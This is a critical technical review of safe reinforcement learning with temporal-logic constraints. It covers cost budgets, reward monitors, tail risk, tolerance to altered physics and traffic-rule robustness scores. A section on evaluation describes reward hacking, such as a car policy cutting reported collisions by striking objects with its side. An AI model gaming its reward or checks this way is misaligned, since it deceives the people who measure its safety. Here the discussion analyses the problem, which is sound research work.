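Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the procedure settles near a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective. But their error bound for the budget includes the largest possible overrun, which does not shrink with training, so the theorem does not show that the final policy keeps to its budget.

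### What the PPO experiments measured

The researchers tested the method, PPO-LTL, in two simulators with three random seeds each. In ZonesEnv, a point robot moves among coloured zones, and in CARLA, a car drives through a town. Version A of PPO-LTL has a strict budget and version B a looser one. The baselines include PPO-Mask, which replaces dangerous actions with a fallback such as hard braking; PPO-Shielding, which blocks unsafe actions; PPO-Lagrangian, which has a budget but no LTL monitors; and two other safe-learning methods, TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC.

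| Method | ZonesEnv reward | ZonesEnv wall-hit rate | CARLA collision rate | CARLA collisions | CARLA route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 | 6.0% | 0.408 | 38.0 | 1.0% |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 164.3 | 7.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 103.0 | 7.7% |
| TIRL-PPO | – | – | 0.173 | 7.3 | 8.3% |
| TIRL-SAC | – | – | 0.336 | 57.3 | 2.7% |
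| PPO-LTL, version A | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 154.3 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, version B | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 10.0 | 23.6% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that PPO-LTL consistently reduces safety violations, but the ZonesEnv results do not show this. Plain PPO hits walls least often. Wall hits are also a poor test of the monitors, because they lower the reward, while only breaches of the LTL rules add to the cost. The paper reports the cost of LTL violations only for PPO-Lagrangian (56.98), so readers cannot compare it with the cost for PPO-LTL.

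In CARLA, version A had the lowest reported collision rate, 45% below plain PPO's, but it had 154 collisions while PPO had 8. PPO-Shielding had 164, which the paper cites as a sign of reckless driving. The paper defines a violation rate as violations divided by steps, but PPO's 8 collisions and average run length of 4,030 steps would give a rate of about 0.002, not the reported 0.262. It is therefore unclear whether the collision rate or the collision count better reflects safety. Version A also exceeded the cost budget of 0.02, with an average cost of 0.25.

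Version B is better evidence for the method. It kept its cost at 0.08, within its budget of 0.1, and completed the largest share of its route with few collisions. But its collision rate varied so much between seeds that the improvement over PPO could be due to chance. Other results also suggest a lot of noise. When the researchers removed the rule against collisions, the collision rate was 0.159, about the same as with the rule. A budget of 0.05 led to a higher collision rate (0.273) than either the stricter budget of version A or the looser one of version B.

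### Rewards that stop after the first breach

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build the whole reward from formulas. The designer gives each formula a weight, and a monitor for each formula outputs a reward at every step. A Boolean monitor outputs the weight when the run so far satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. For "eventually reach the flag", the policy gets nothing until it happens to reach it. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* reports that learned policies often ignore LTL constraints because the signal is so rare.

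A quantitative monitor gives each proposition a value from 0 to 1 and stores running minimums and maximums. In one task, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The proposition "balanced" has the value (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, which is 1 for an upright pole and 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians, or 12 degrees. The formula "always balanced" takes the lowest value so far and has a weight of 4. If the worst tilt so far is 0.15 radians, the formula's value is 0.28 and it contributes 1.13 to the reward at each step. Smaller tilts later don't change this contribution, so the rule no longer rewards the policy for holding the pole straighter.

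Once the policy violates a safety rule, the monitor also replaces the entire reward, including the part from other formulas, with a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run. Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car, which should not be able to bring its total reward back above zero after running a red light. The invented 100-step runs below show the result for a fixed value of −1.

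| Run | Total from the first breach onwards |
|---|---|
| The car touches a kerb at step 2, then drives perfectly | −99 |
| The car runs a red light at step 50, then drives perfectly | −51 |
| The car runs a red light at step 50, then every later one, and hits two cars | −51 |
| The car hits a pedestrian at step 99 | −2 |

The total depends on when the first breach happens, not on how serious it is or what follows. This may deter a first breach, but it gives the policy no incentive to limit the damage afterwards. The same weakness lets a flight control system shut down when the 101st plane arrives. If the policy can end the run, a negative fixed value also rewards it for doing so quickly, for instance by crashing.

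*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) arranges STL formulas in a tree of subtasks. The main reward is the change in robustness from one step to the next. The robustness of an "always" rule is its minimum over time, so safe behaviour after a breach cannot raise it, and this reward gives the controller no reason to return to safety. The method therefore adds a penalty at every unsafe step, proportional to the size of the breach at that step. If the rule is to stay 2 m away from people, ten steps at 10 cm too close receive the same total penalty as one step at 1 m too close.

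Krsmanović and Finkbeiner compared their method with five baselines on tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid hazards. In a grid world, the method satisfied the specification in 85% of test runs, compared with 74% for a plain robustness reward. In a continuous task, it succeeded in 64% of runs, compared with 14% for the best baseline. The method also teaches the subtasks one at a time, and Krsmanović and Finkbeiner attribute the improvement to this curriculum. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

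### Reward monitors against handwritten rewards

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with handwritten reward functions in twelve small simulated environments. They judged the policies by task completion, a score from 0 to 100% that the policies never received during training. The table shows the average over all training runs, including the early episodes.

| Environment | Handwritten reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
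|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
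| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in eleven environments, and the handwritten reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine. The gap between the two monitors is by far the largest in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height. There the quantitative version also rewarded speed and had a goal weight of 50 instead of 10, so the graded values may not explain the whole difference.

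The paper reports no violation rates, and task completion is a poor substitute for them. In Island Navigation, an agent that enters the water scores zero, but an agent that stays dry and makes little progress also scores close to zero.

### Whose priorities the weights express

The designer sets the weights in both designs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say in one place that their weights reflect the severity of a violation and in another that they reflect the relative importance of the rule, and they do not list the values. A fixed weight per rule can express only importance. If every collision receives the same penalty, the total does not distinguish a scraped bumper from a head-on crash.

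Weights can also have effects that the designer did not intend. PPO-LTL adds a penalty at each step until the policy achieves a goal. If each step of waiting adds 0.1 and a collision adds 5, a car can lower its total penalty by causing a collision that saves more than 50 steps of waiting. The paper describes one version with a shared penalty limit and another with a separate limit and penalty multiplier for each rule. With separate limits, doubling both a rule's weight and its limit leaves the constraint unchanged, so the weights no longer determine how the policy trades one rule against another.

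Adalat and Belardinelli list their weights. In the Taxi environment, for example, reaching the destination has a weight of 100 and hitting a wall has a weight of −50. They chose these numbers to guide learning and did not compare them with any estimate of harm. The appendix gives "never reach a hole" in Frozen Lake a weight of −10, which by the paper's definitions would penalise the agent for every step it stays safe. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the trained agents did fairly well.

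One remedy is to make the cost depend on the size of the breach. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a cost that rises from zero to one as a car moves further outside a set of safe states. This separates slight breaches from severe ones, although all breaches beyond the upper limit receive the same cost of one.

### Ten small violations or one large one

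A budget on expected cost depends only on the average over runs. It therefore treats a policy that commits ten violations of cost 1 in every run the same as one that commits a single violation of cost 100 in every tenth run, since both average a cost of 10 per run.

| | Ten of cost 1, every run | One of cost 100, every tenth run |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 10 | 10 |
| Runs with a violation | 100% | 10% |
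| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs | 10 | 100 |

The multiplier λ depends only on the average cost, so it penalizes these policies equally. That is reasonable if the costs measure harm accurately and the engineer cares only about total long-run harm, but not if the large violation is more than a hundred times as bad as a small one, or if rare disasters deserve extra caution.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested how often policies that meet a cost budget on average far exceed it in their worst runs. They trained policies with five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per run. Across nine combinations of method and task, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine, the average over all runs was also over budget, so checking it would have caught the problem. The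 ninth averaged 19 over all runs and 139 over the worst tenth, and it earned little task reward.

The researchers also tried stricter constraints, including some aimed at the worst runs. In 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, policies trained with these constraints lost most of their task performance, and their worst runs still exceeded the budget. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst runs within budget while preserving task performance. The costs in these experiments count violations at each step, so a run's cost of 100 may come entirely from slight breaches.

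A limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs can also hide a single very high cost. Over 100 runs, a limit of 25 accepts a worst tenth of ten runs that cost 20 each, but also one of nine runs that cost zero and one that costs 200. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, but not how far the cost exceeds it.

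### Evaluating a policy with the score it trained on

A score that ranks untrained policies well may not do so for policies trained to optimise it. Suppose a simulator reports a collision only when the car's front sensor registers an impact. Among policies that crash at random, fewer reported collisions usually mean safer driving. Training can reduce reported collisions by teaching the car to brake or by teaching it to hit things with its side. New test runs that use the same sensor do not reveal the difference.

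This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of success separately from the training reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy every added safety constraint and still exploit a badly specified reward. An inactive policy can also get a low violation score, which is one reason to check which clauses of a specification were relevant to the policy, as *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) does.

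The experiments above all evaluate policies with a measure that differs from the training objective but is closely related to it. Tetteh and Fleming use the same costs for training and evaluation and change only how they combine them across runs. Task completion in the cart-and-pole environment is the average of "balanced" and "at the goal", the two propositions that also determine the monitor's reward. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner train on the robustness of a specification and then count how often the policy satisfies it.

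Krsmanović and Finkbeiner note that in random environments, the policy with the highest expected training score need not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. For example, a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 scores 0.1 on average. One that succeeds with a margin of 1 in 80% of runs and narrowly fails in the rest scores about 0.8. Training on the score favours the second policy, although it violates the specification in 20% of runs.

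None of these experiments measures violations independently of the training signal, for example with separate sensors or human judges. Therefore, they cannot show whether a temporal-logic score remains reliable after a policy has trained on it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) suggests a way to test this. Its simulated cleaning task has a deliberate gap between the training reward and the true objective, so researchers can measure how far a policy exploits it.

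## A trained car under altered physics: how much deviation the controller tolerates

A controller can satisfy its safety rules in the simulator where it trained but violate them under different physics. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with CarRun, a simulated task in which a small four-wheeled car drives between two boundaries that it can cross without a collision. The rule in STL is □(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂), which means the car's sideways position y and speed v must always stay within fixed limits.

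A controller trained by reinforcement learning followed this rule under the simulator's default settings. The researchers then changed the turn multiplier and the speed multiplier, which set how strongly the car responds to the controller's commands. With these changes, the same controller drove erratically, and in at least one run the car crossed a boundary.

### The simulator as an unstated assumption

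The two-client arbiter's specification had the form "assumption implies guarantee", so the arbiter did not have to meet its guarantee when the clients clashed. The CarRun rule has no assumption, so it applies however the car responds. This removes that exception, but the engineer also has no statement of when to expect the controller to keep the rule.

That information is in the simulator. The default turn multiplier is 20 and the default speed multiplier is 0.5, so a controller trained only with these values is never trained on a car that responds differently. The unwritten assumption is that the multipliers are always exactly 20 and 0.5, and that friction, mass and every other fixed number also keep their simulator values. No real car satisfies this assumption exactly, so it matters how large a violation the controller can tolerate.

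Engineers can weaken the assumption by training with a range of values for each physical parameter instead of one fixed value. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues note that such training generally gives no formal guarantee for those ranges.

### Tolerance as a set of deviations

Let δ be a list of parameter values, here the turn and speed multipliers. The controller tolerates δ if every trajectory that can occur under δ has a robustness value of at least zero. Its tolerance is the set of all δ that it tolerates. For CarRun, this set is a region in the plane whose axes are the two multipliers.

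Under this definition, a single violating trajectory rules out δ, even if it occurs once in a million runs. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work.

Nobody can compute this region for a black-box policy. To show that the controller tolerates even one deviation δ, an engineer would have to rule out a violation in every possible trajectory, but can only observe individual runs. The region may also have holes or consist of separate pieces, so checking a few points along its edge would not be enough.

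The researchers therefore look for the smallest deviation that breaks the rule. They minimise the distance ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0, where Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness value of any trajectory under δ. They argue that small deviations are the most likely in practice and that engineers should deal with them first. Like k-resilience, the result measures how far the environment can deviate before the controller fails.

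### A search within a search

Existing tools can search for violations, but they minimise a single score. If that score is the sum of the deviation's size and the robustness value, the tool can select a larger deviation than is needed to break the rule. For example, if a deviation of size 0.16 gives a robustness value of −0.01 and one of size 0.40 gives −0.50, the sums are 0.15 and −0.10. The tool then selects the larger deviation, although the smaller one also breaks the rule.

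Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues separate the two goals:

1. An outer search proposes several deviations.
2. For each deviation, an inner search simulates up to 100 runs and looks for the lowest robustness value.
3. The outer search scores each deviation by this value and by its distance from δ₀, then uses the scores to propose new deviations.

Both searches use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates at random and gradually shifts its sampling towards the best ones.

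The robustness value sometimes gives the outer search little guidance, as these two deviations in CarRun show.

| | Turn multiplier | Speed multiplier | Distance from default | Lowest robustness value found | Similarity of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation A | 16.566 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| Deviation B | 15.136 | 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

The car obeys the rule under both deviations, with nearly the same margin. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the car's worst trajectory under each deviation and its worst trajectory under the default settings, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. The researchers expect a policy to overfit to the physics it trained on, so they treat a change in the worst trajectory as an early sign of trouble. The worst trajectory changes more under deviation A, so the heuristic steers the search toward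 A.

### The deviations found in 2024

The 2024 experiments covered six simulated systems. Each method had three attempts per system, with 10,000 simulations per attempt. The table shows the smallest deviation that led to a violation.

| System | Single score | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
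| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found smaller violating deviations than the single-score search wherever both could run. The similarity heuristic helped in four systems and made the result worse in two. With only three attempts per method, chance could explain small differences such as the one between 0.161 and 0.156.

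Each figure is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest violation, because a better search might find a closer one. A search can also miss violations entirely. For the lunar lander, the single-score search found none in 30,000 simulations, although the controller fails at a distance of 0.020.

The CarRun figures also show that the danger of a deviation depends on its direction as well as its distance from the default. The controller fails under some deviation at a distance of 0.156, but the search found no violation under deviations A and B, which are further away. The smallest violating deviation shows the direction in which the controller is weakest, and the controller may tolerate much larger changes in other directions.

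The search does not check whether any controller could handle the violating deviation it finds, so a small distance can reflect a hard task or a fragile controller.

### The choice of scale

The distance combines a change in steering with a change in speed, so the two need a common scale. The published distances for deviations A and B are consistent with dividing changes in the turn multiplier by about 30 and changes in the speed multiplier by about 0.6, which are probably the widths of the search ranges. Dividing by the default values of 20 and 0.5 is just as reasonable, but it gives distances of 0.250 for A and 0.265 for B, which reverses their order. If the divisors are the widths of the search ranges, searching a wider range of turn multipliers also reduces how much a given steering change adds to the distance.

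The argument that the smallest deviation is the most likely one therefore holds only if the scale reflects how much each parameter varies in practice. An engineer could measure that variation on a sample of real cars. The distances in the table also cannot be compared between systems, because the systems have different parameters and rules.

Another option is to measure each kind of deviation on its own scale. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) tests a drone policy by changing one kind of parameter at a time. It varies the drone's mass relative to its normal value, the motors' response times in seconds, their positions in metres and their angles in degrees. This shows which changes the policy can handle separately, but not whether it can handle several at once.

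### How bad the resulting violation is

Tolerance measures how far the physics can deviate from what was assumed before the controller fails, but not how severe the failure is. Suppose two controllers both first fail at a deviation of 0.156. At a deviation of 0.2, one lets the car cross the boundary by a centimetre and the other by two metres. Their tolerance is the same, but most engineers would much prefer the first.

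The inner search already produces a grade for the harm, since Γ(δ) is the robustness value of the worst run found. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues plot Γ(δ) for some systems on a 20-by-20 grid of deviations, which takes far more simulations than the search. Such a plot can show whether violations grow gradually or suddenly as the physics changes. It has the same weaknesses as robustness values, which do not depend on how long the car stays outside the boundary.

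### Guarantees against bounded disturbances

Majumdar and colleagues connect the two grades with a guarantee that the controller still gets within σγ of its target when a disturbance of up to γ pushes the system off course at each step. The guarantee applies to systems with a finite number of states and a defined distance between any two of them.

In their example, the system starts at distance 5 from the target, and γ is 1. One controller takes a two-step route that begins with a move of length 1. The disturbance can cancel this move every time, so the system may never leave the start, and σ is 5. Another controller takes a three-step route with moves of length 4, 3 and 1. The disturbance cannot undo the two long moves, so the system always gets to within 1 of the target, and σ is 1. Both controllers reach the target when undisturbed, so a pass-or-fail test without disturbances does not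 distinguish them.

The general proof uses a rank function R, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. It is the discrete counterpart of a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a physical system settles down. In the simplest case, the argument has four steps:

1. Without a disturbance, each step lowers R by at least c·d, where d is the current distance to the target and c is a constant.
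2. R changes by at most K per unit of distance, so a disturbance can raise it by at most Kγ.
3. R therefore keeps falling as long as c·d is greater than Kγ.
4. The system must eventually come within Kγ/c of the target, so σ = K/c.

This bound can be loose. For the three-step route, the paper's rank function has K = 12 and c = 2, which gives σ = 6, although the true value is 1. Majumdar and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the exact value for a given controller, but it requires a complete finite model.

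### What a learned controller would need

The exact algorithm would also work for a trained policy if the system had few enough states to list each one with the policy's action. For a neural network that drives a car, an engineer would need a model of the car's motion, a limit γ on how far the real motion departs from the model at each step, and a proof that some rank function decreases when this network controls the car.

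Recent work on bounded disturbances mostly starts from a known model. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) divides a continuous state space into cells, synthesises a controller for the resulting finite model, and calculates how large a perturbation each cell can tolerate before the specification is at risk. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) designs the controller to withstand the largest possible disturbance. Its solutions are exact for certain linear systems and carry a probabilistic guarantee for nonlinear ones.

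The limit γ can be derived from data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at many sampled states and derives a bound on the difference for every state and input. The derivation requires limits on how quickly the difference can change between samples and on how random the simulator is. A wheeled robot whose controller was based on an earlier method, which ignored this randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new bound applies to the simulator's average next state, and the simulator is still a substitute for the real world.

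One way to prove a network safe is to train it to imitate a controller that has already been proven safe. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows that the network keeps the original controller's safety guarantee if its imitation error stays within what that controller tolerates. A policy learned by trial and error has no original controller to compare it with.

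The bound in *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) requires neither a model nor a rank function. Suppose a policy violates its specification with probability at most ε in runs of T steps. If a change in the physics makes no transition more than α times as likely as before, and the starting conditions stay the same, the new probability is at most ε·αᵀ. This bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the paper's experiment, which changed the policy and not the physics, ε was 0.009 and T was 21, and the bound reached 1 at an α of about 1.25. With the same ε and a run of 500 steps, even an α of 1.01 would push the bound above 1. In a simulator without randomness, a new turn multiplier can send the car to states it could never have reached from the same position with the same command, so no finite α exists.

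*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) derives a safety bound from the error in predicting the next state. It notes that reducing the failure rate to zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

### Deviations outside the list

A tolerance test covers only the parameters its designers thought to vary. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested trained policies on a simulated car that must reach goals while limiting its safety costs. A run failed if the car did not complete its task or exceeded its safety budget. The table shows the results for the paper's most reliable car policy, with 10,000 runs per setting.

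| Change from training conditions | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Mass and friction each up to 25% higher or lower | 4.6–5.3% |
| Random sensor noise of 5% | 56% |
| Random sensor noise of 10% | 77% |

The policy tolerated changes in mass and friction better than sensor noise, so testing only mass and friction would have overstated its tolerance. Most of the extra failures under sensor noise were missed tasks, but 5% noise also raised the share of runs over the safety budget from 3% to 12%.

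Larger deviations did not always raise the failure rate. A five-step delay between command and action reduced the failure rate of another policy, trained without a safety budget, from 19.5% to 12.4%. The problem of scale also reappears. An adversarial attack on the sensors with a stated size of 0.06 left the first policy's failure rate at 4.7%, although random noise of size 0.05 raised it to 56%. Either the attack was weak or the two sizes are measured on different scales.

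Repeated sampling gives a statistical upper limit on the failure rate in each setting, which a search does not. But the limit applies only to the settings tested, and the sample may miss a rare worst case.

Other studies since 2024 have tested much larger policies, which control robot arms from camera images. In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied 13 attributes in 50 two-armed tasks, including the mass of objects, friction and the damping of joints. Five policies succeeded in 77–93% of runs when only the appearance and layout of the scene varied, and in 32–44% when the 13 attributes varied too. They discarded any setting in which a planning program could not complete the task, so the failures were not caused by impossible conditions. They varied all the attributes together, including the camera's position, so the averages do not show which changes lowered the success rates.

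These tests hold the physical attributes constant during a run, but real conditions can change partway through, such as when a robot picks something up and its load changes. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies under eleven physical changes that were not visible to the camera, and the average success rate was 27.8%. Its method estimates the change while the robot is working by comparing the robot's commands with its actual motion. If the arm moves only half as far as commanded, the method infers a multiplier of 0.5, much like the multipliers in CarRun, and scales up the next commands. This raised the average success rate to 62.9%.

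An engineer could also use such an estimate to see how far the robot has strayed from its training conditions, which a tolerance test done in advance cannot show. The estimate works best for systematic changes. When the robot's movement errors were random and averaged zero, there was no constant deviation to estimate, and one policy's success rate rose only from 58.9% to 62.8%.

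## Traffic rules on recorded roads: a margin that accounts for vehicle dynamics

Suppose a rule requires cars to stay at least 30 m behind a lorry, which is driving at a constant speed. Two cars are 20 m behind it. One is closing the gap at 5 m/s and will hit the lorry in four seconds unless it slows down. The other is falling back at 5 m/s and will comply in two seconds. Both cars have an STL margin of −10 at this moment, because the margin depends only on the distance.

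An engineer can fix this rule by making the required distance depend on speed. *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (Gressenbuch and Althoff, 2021) does this for German motorways, defining the margin as the gap minus a safe distance that depends on the motion of both vehicles. But traffic rules also contain predicates (true-or-false conditions) that have no obvious margin.

### Predicates without a natural distance

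*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) describes how to derive formal rules from traffic law, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Its safe-distance rule applies to a car if another vehicle is ahead of it in the same lane and has not cut in during the last few seconds.

Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if they occupy at least one common lane. A count of zero shared lanes does not show how close the vehicles are to sharing one. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore constructed a margin by hand, based on how far a vehicle would have to move sideways to change whether the two share a lane.

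"Cutting in" is harder, because a car cuts in when it is partly in another vehicle's lane and heading towards that vehicle. The handmade margin is the smallest of several terms, which include distances and an angle, so the units problem arises again within a single predicate. To compare the terms, Gressenbuch and Althoff divide sideways distances by 20 m and angles by π. A car that cuts in at an angle of 3 degrees therefore scores at most 0.017, even if it is already halfway across the line.

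### Counting possible futures

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, replaced the handmade margins with one procedure that needs only a true-or-false test for each predicate. It simulates many possible motions of the car and counts how often the predicate keeps its current truth value:

1. Draw 1,000 random end states for the car, 1.5 seconds ahead. Its speed can change by up to 17.25 m/s and its sideways position by up to 5 m.
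2. Connect the current state to each end state with a smooth curve, and discard the motions that the car could not physically perform.
3. Combine the remaining motions with the recorded motions of the other vehicles.
4. At each time step, calculate the share of these futures in which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these shares over the 1.5 seconds is P.
5. Rescale P to lie between 0 and 1, and add a minus sign if the predicate is false now.

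For a predicate that is currently false, the score is

ρ = −(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest values of P among such cases in the data. A predicate that is currently true has its own two limits and no minus sign. For the safe-distance predicate, P ranged from 0 to 0.78 among violations in the training data, so a P of 0.70 gives a score of −0.90. The scores of the predicates then go into the usual STL rules for "and", "or" and the temporal operators.

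The invented example below applies this idea to the two cars behind the lorry. It leaves out the rescaling and uses a few constant accelerations instead of random motions.

| Accelerations tried (m/s²) | Horizon | Car closing in | Car falling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8, −4, 0, +4 | 1.5 s | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| −8, −4, 0, +4 | 3 s | −0.94 | −0.62 |
| −2, 0, +2 | 1.5 s | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first two rows, the car closing in correctly gets the worse score. The third evaluator tries only gentle manoeuvres, none of which restores the 30 m gap within 1.5 seconds, so its score does not distinguish the cars.

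The procedure also gives equal weight to a future in which the car crashes and one in which it stays a metre too close. It measures how hard a violation is to escape, which is only indirectly related to how much harm the violation could do.

### Making the score fast enough for planning

Simulating all these futures takes too long for a car that has to plan while driving, and the car does not know what the other vehicles will do. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate the scores in advance from recorded traffic and train a Gaussian process on them. This regression method estimates the score of a new situation from the scores of similar ones, giving more weight to the most similar. Its inputs include speeds, distances to the lane edges and the predicate's current truth value. An estimate takes less than 5 milliseconds per predicate.

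If the estimate has the wrong sign, the method sets it to zero, so the score never contradicts the true-or-false test. Even without this correction, the sign was almost always right on test data, as expected given that the current truth value is one of the inputs. Lin and colleagues do not report how closely the estimates match the simulated scores in magnitude, which matters more for grading violations.

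### The test on German motorways

The test used highD, a dataset of about 110,000 vehicle trajectories that researchers recorded with drones above six sections of German motorway. Gressenbuch and Althoff had already checked the recorded drivers against three formal rules. The drivers exceeded the speed limit in 36.65% of time steps, were too close to the vehicle ahead in 11.47%, and braked abruptly without good reason in 0.02%.

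Lin and colleagues first compared how widely the two kinds of score vary over 1,000 situations. The table gives the variance for five of the eleven predicates.

| Predicate | Handmade margin | Model predictive robustness |
|---|---|---|
| In the same lane | 0.017 | 0.602 |
| In a single lane | 0.0005 | 0.080 |
| Cuts in | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Keeps a safe distance | 0.459 | 0.937 |
| Keeps the lane's speed limit | 0.141 | 0.379 |

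They count the wider spread as an advantage, because the handmade margins mostly stay close to zero. Those margins have to leave room for rare extremes, such as vehicles many lanes apart. But a wider spread does not make a score more accurate, and multiplying the handmade margins by a constant would also widen their spread. A better argument for the new score is that its same-lane value depends on the vehicles' relative speed, which the handmade margin ignores.

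Rescaling can also magnify noise. Among cases of abrupt braking, P ranged only from 0.387 to 0.415, so a P of 0.39 gives a score of 0.11 and a P of 0.41 gives 0.81. With 1,000 random futures, sampling error can shift P by up to about 0.015, which is about half of P's range. The regression smooths out some of this noise.

The second experiment used the scores in a motion planner. The planner generates several hundred candidate trajectories, discards those that lead to a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Lin and colleagues subtracted a robustness term from the cost so the planner would prefer trajectories that satisfy the three rules by a wide margin. They then compared its choices with what the human drivers did in 100 random scenarios.

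| Score used in planning and evaluation | Planned trajectories that beat the human driver's | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade margins | 53.95% | 48.08% |
| Model predictive robustness | 88.23% | 51.84% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the planner obeyed the rules more robustly than the human drivers. The result shows that a planner can use the new score effectively. It is weaker evidence that the score is a better measure, because each version of the planner was graded with the score it had optimised, and the human drivers optimised neither score. The paper does not report how many rules each planner broke, or how the two planners compare under a single measure. Some of the improvement may also come from the planner driving more slowly than people who often speed. Neither percentage can be a share of exactly 100 trajectories, so it is unclear what they are percentages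 of.

The planner itself was not a learned controller. It used a hand-designed search, and only its estimate of the score came from training.

### A stop-line violation that scores almost zero

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to intersections. The system takes a planned trajectory that breaks a rule and changes it as late as possible to make it comply. There are usually several ways to comply with a rule, and the system uses model predictive robustness to decide which to try first. It starts with the condition whose score is closest to zero, since that should be the easiest to change.

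In one example, a car crossed a stop line without first stopping for the required three seconds. The system scored five conditions, any one of which would have satisfied the rule.

| Condition that would satisfy the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The line was already behind the car one step earlier | −0.001 |
| The line stays in front of the car | −0.968 |
| The car has made the required stop | −0.970 |
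| There is no stop sign | −1.000 |
| A traffic light controls the junction | −1.000 |

The first condition limits the rule to the moment of crossing. One step earlier, the car was about to cross in nearly every simulated future, so the method treats "the line is in front" as almost false already. But no manoeuvre can change where the car was one step ago, so the system found no repair for this condition and moved on to the second, which led the car to brake and stop before the line.

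The repair system needed one extra attempt because of the mistake, but the mistake would be much more serious for an engineer who wants to grade the violation. STL gives an "or" the highest of its parts' scores, so the whole rule scores −0.001 or even closer to zero, although the car ran a stop sign. The same thing could happen at other stop lines, because a car is always just in front of the line right before it crosses.

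Handmade margins can fail in a similar way. Gressenbuch and Althoff divide distances along the road by 200 m. A car that follows another at 2 m is only 2 m away from no longer being behind it, in which case the safe-distance rule would not apply, so its score is −0.01 at worst. A car that keeps 45 m when the rule requires 50 m can score −0.025, which counts as a worse violation. As with assumptions and guarantees, engineers should score the required behaviour separately from the conditions under which the rule applies.

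### One trace, several grades

Everyone who knows the positions and the formula will compute the same geometric margin. A model predictive score also depends on the vehicle model, the horizon, the range of motions, the data used for rescaling and the regression. Two evaluators who make different choices about these can give the same trace different grades, or even rank two traces differently.

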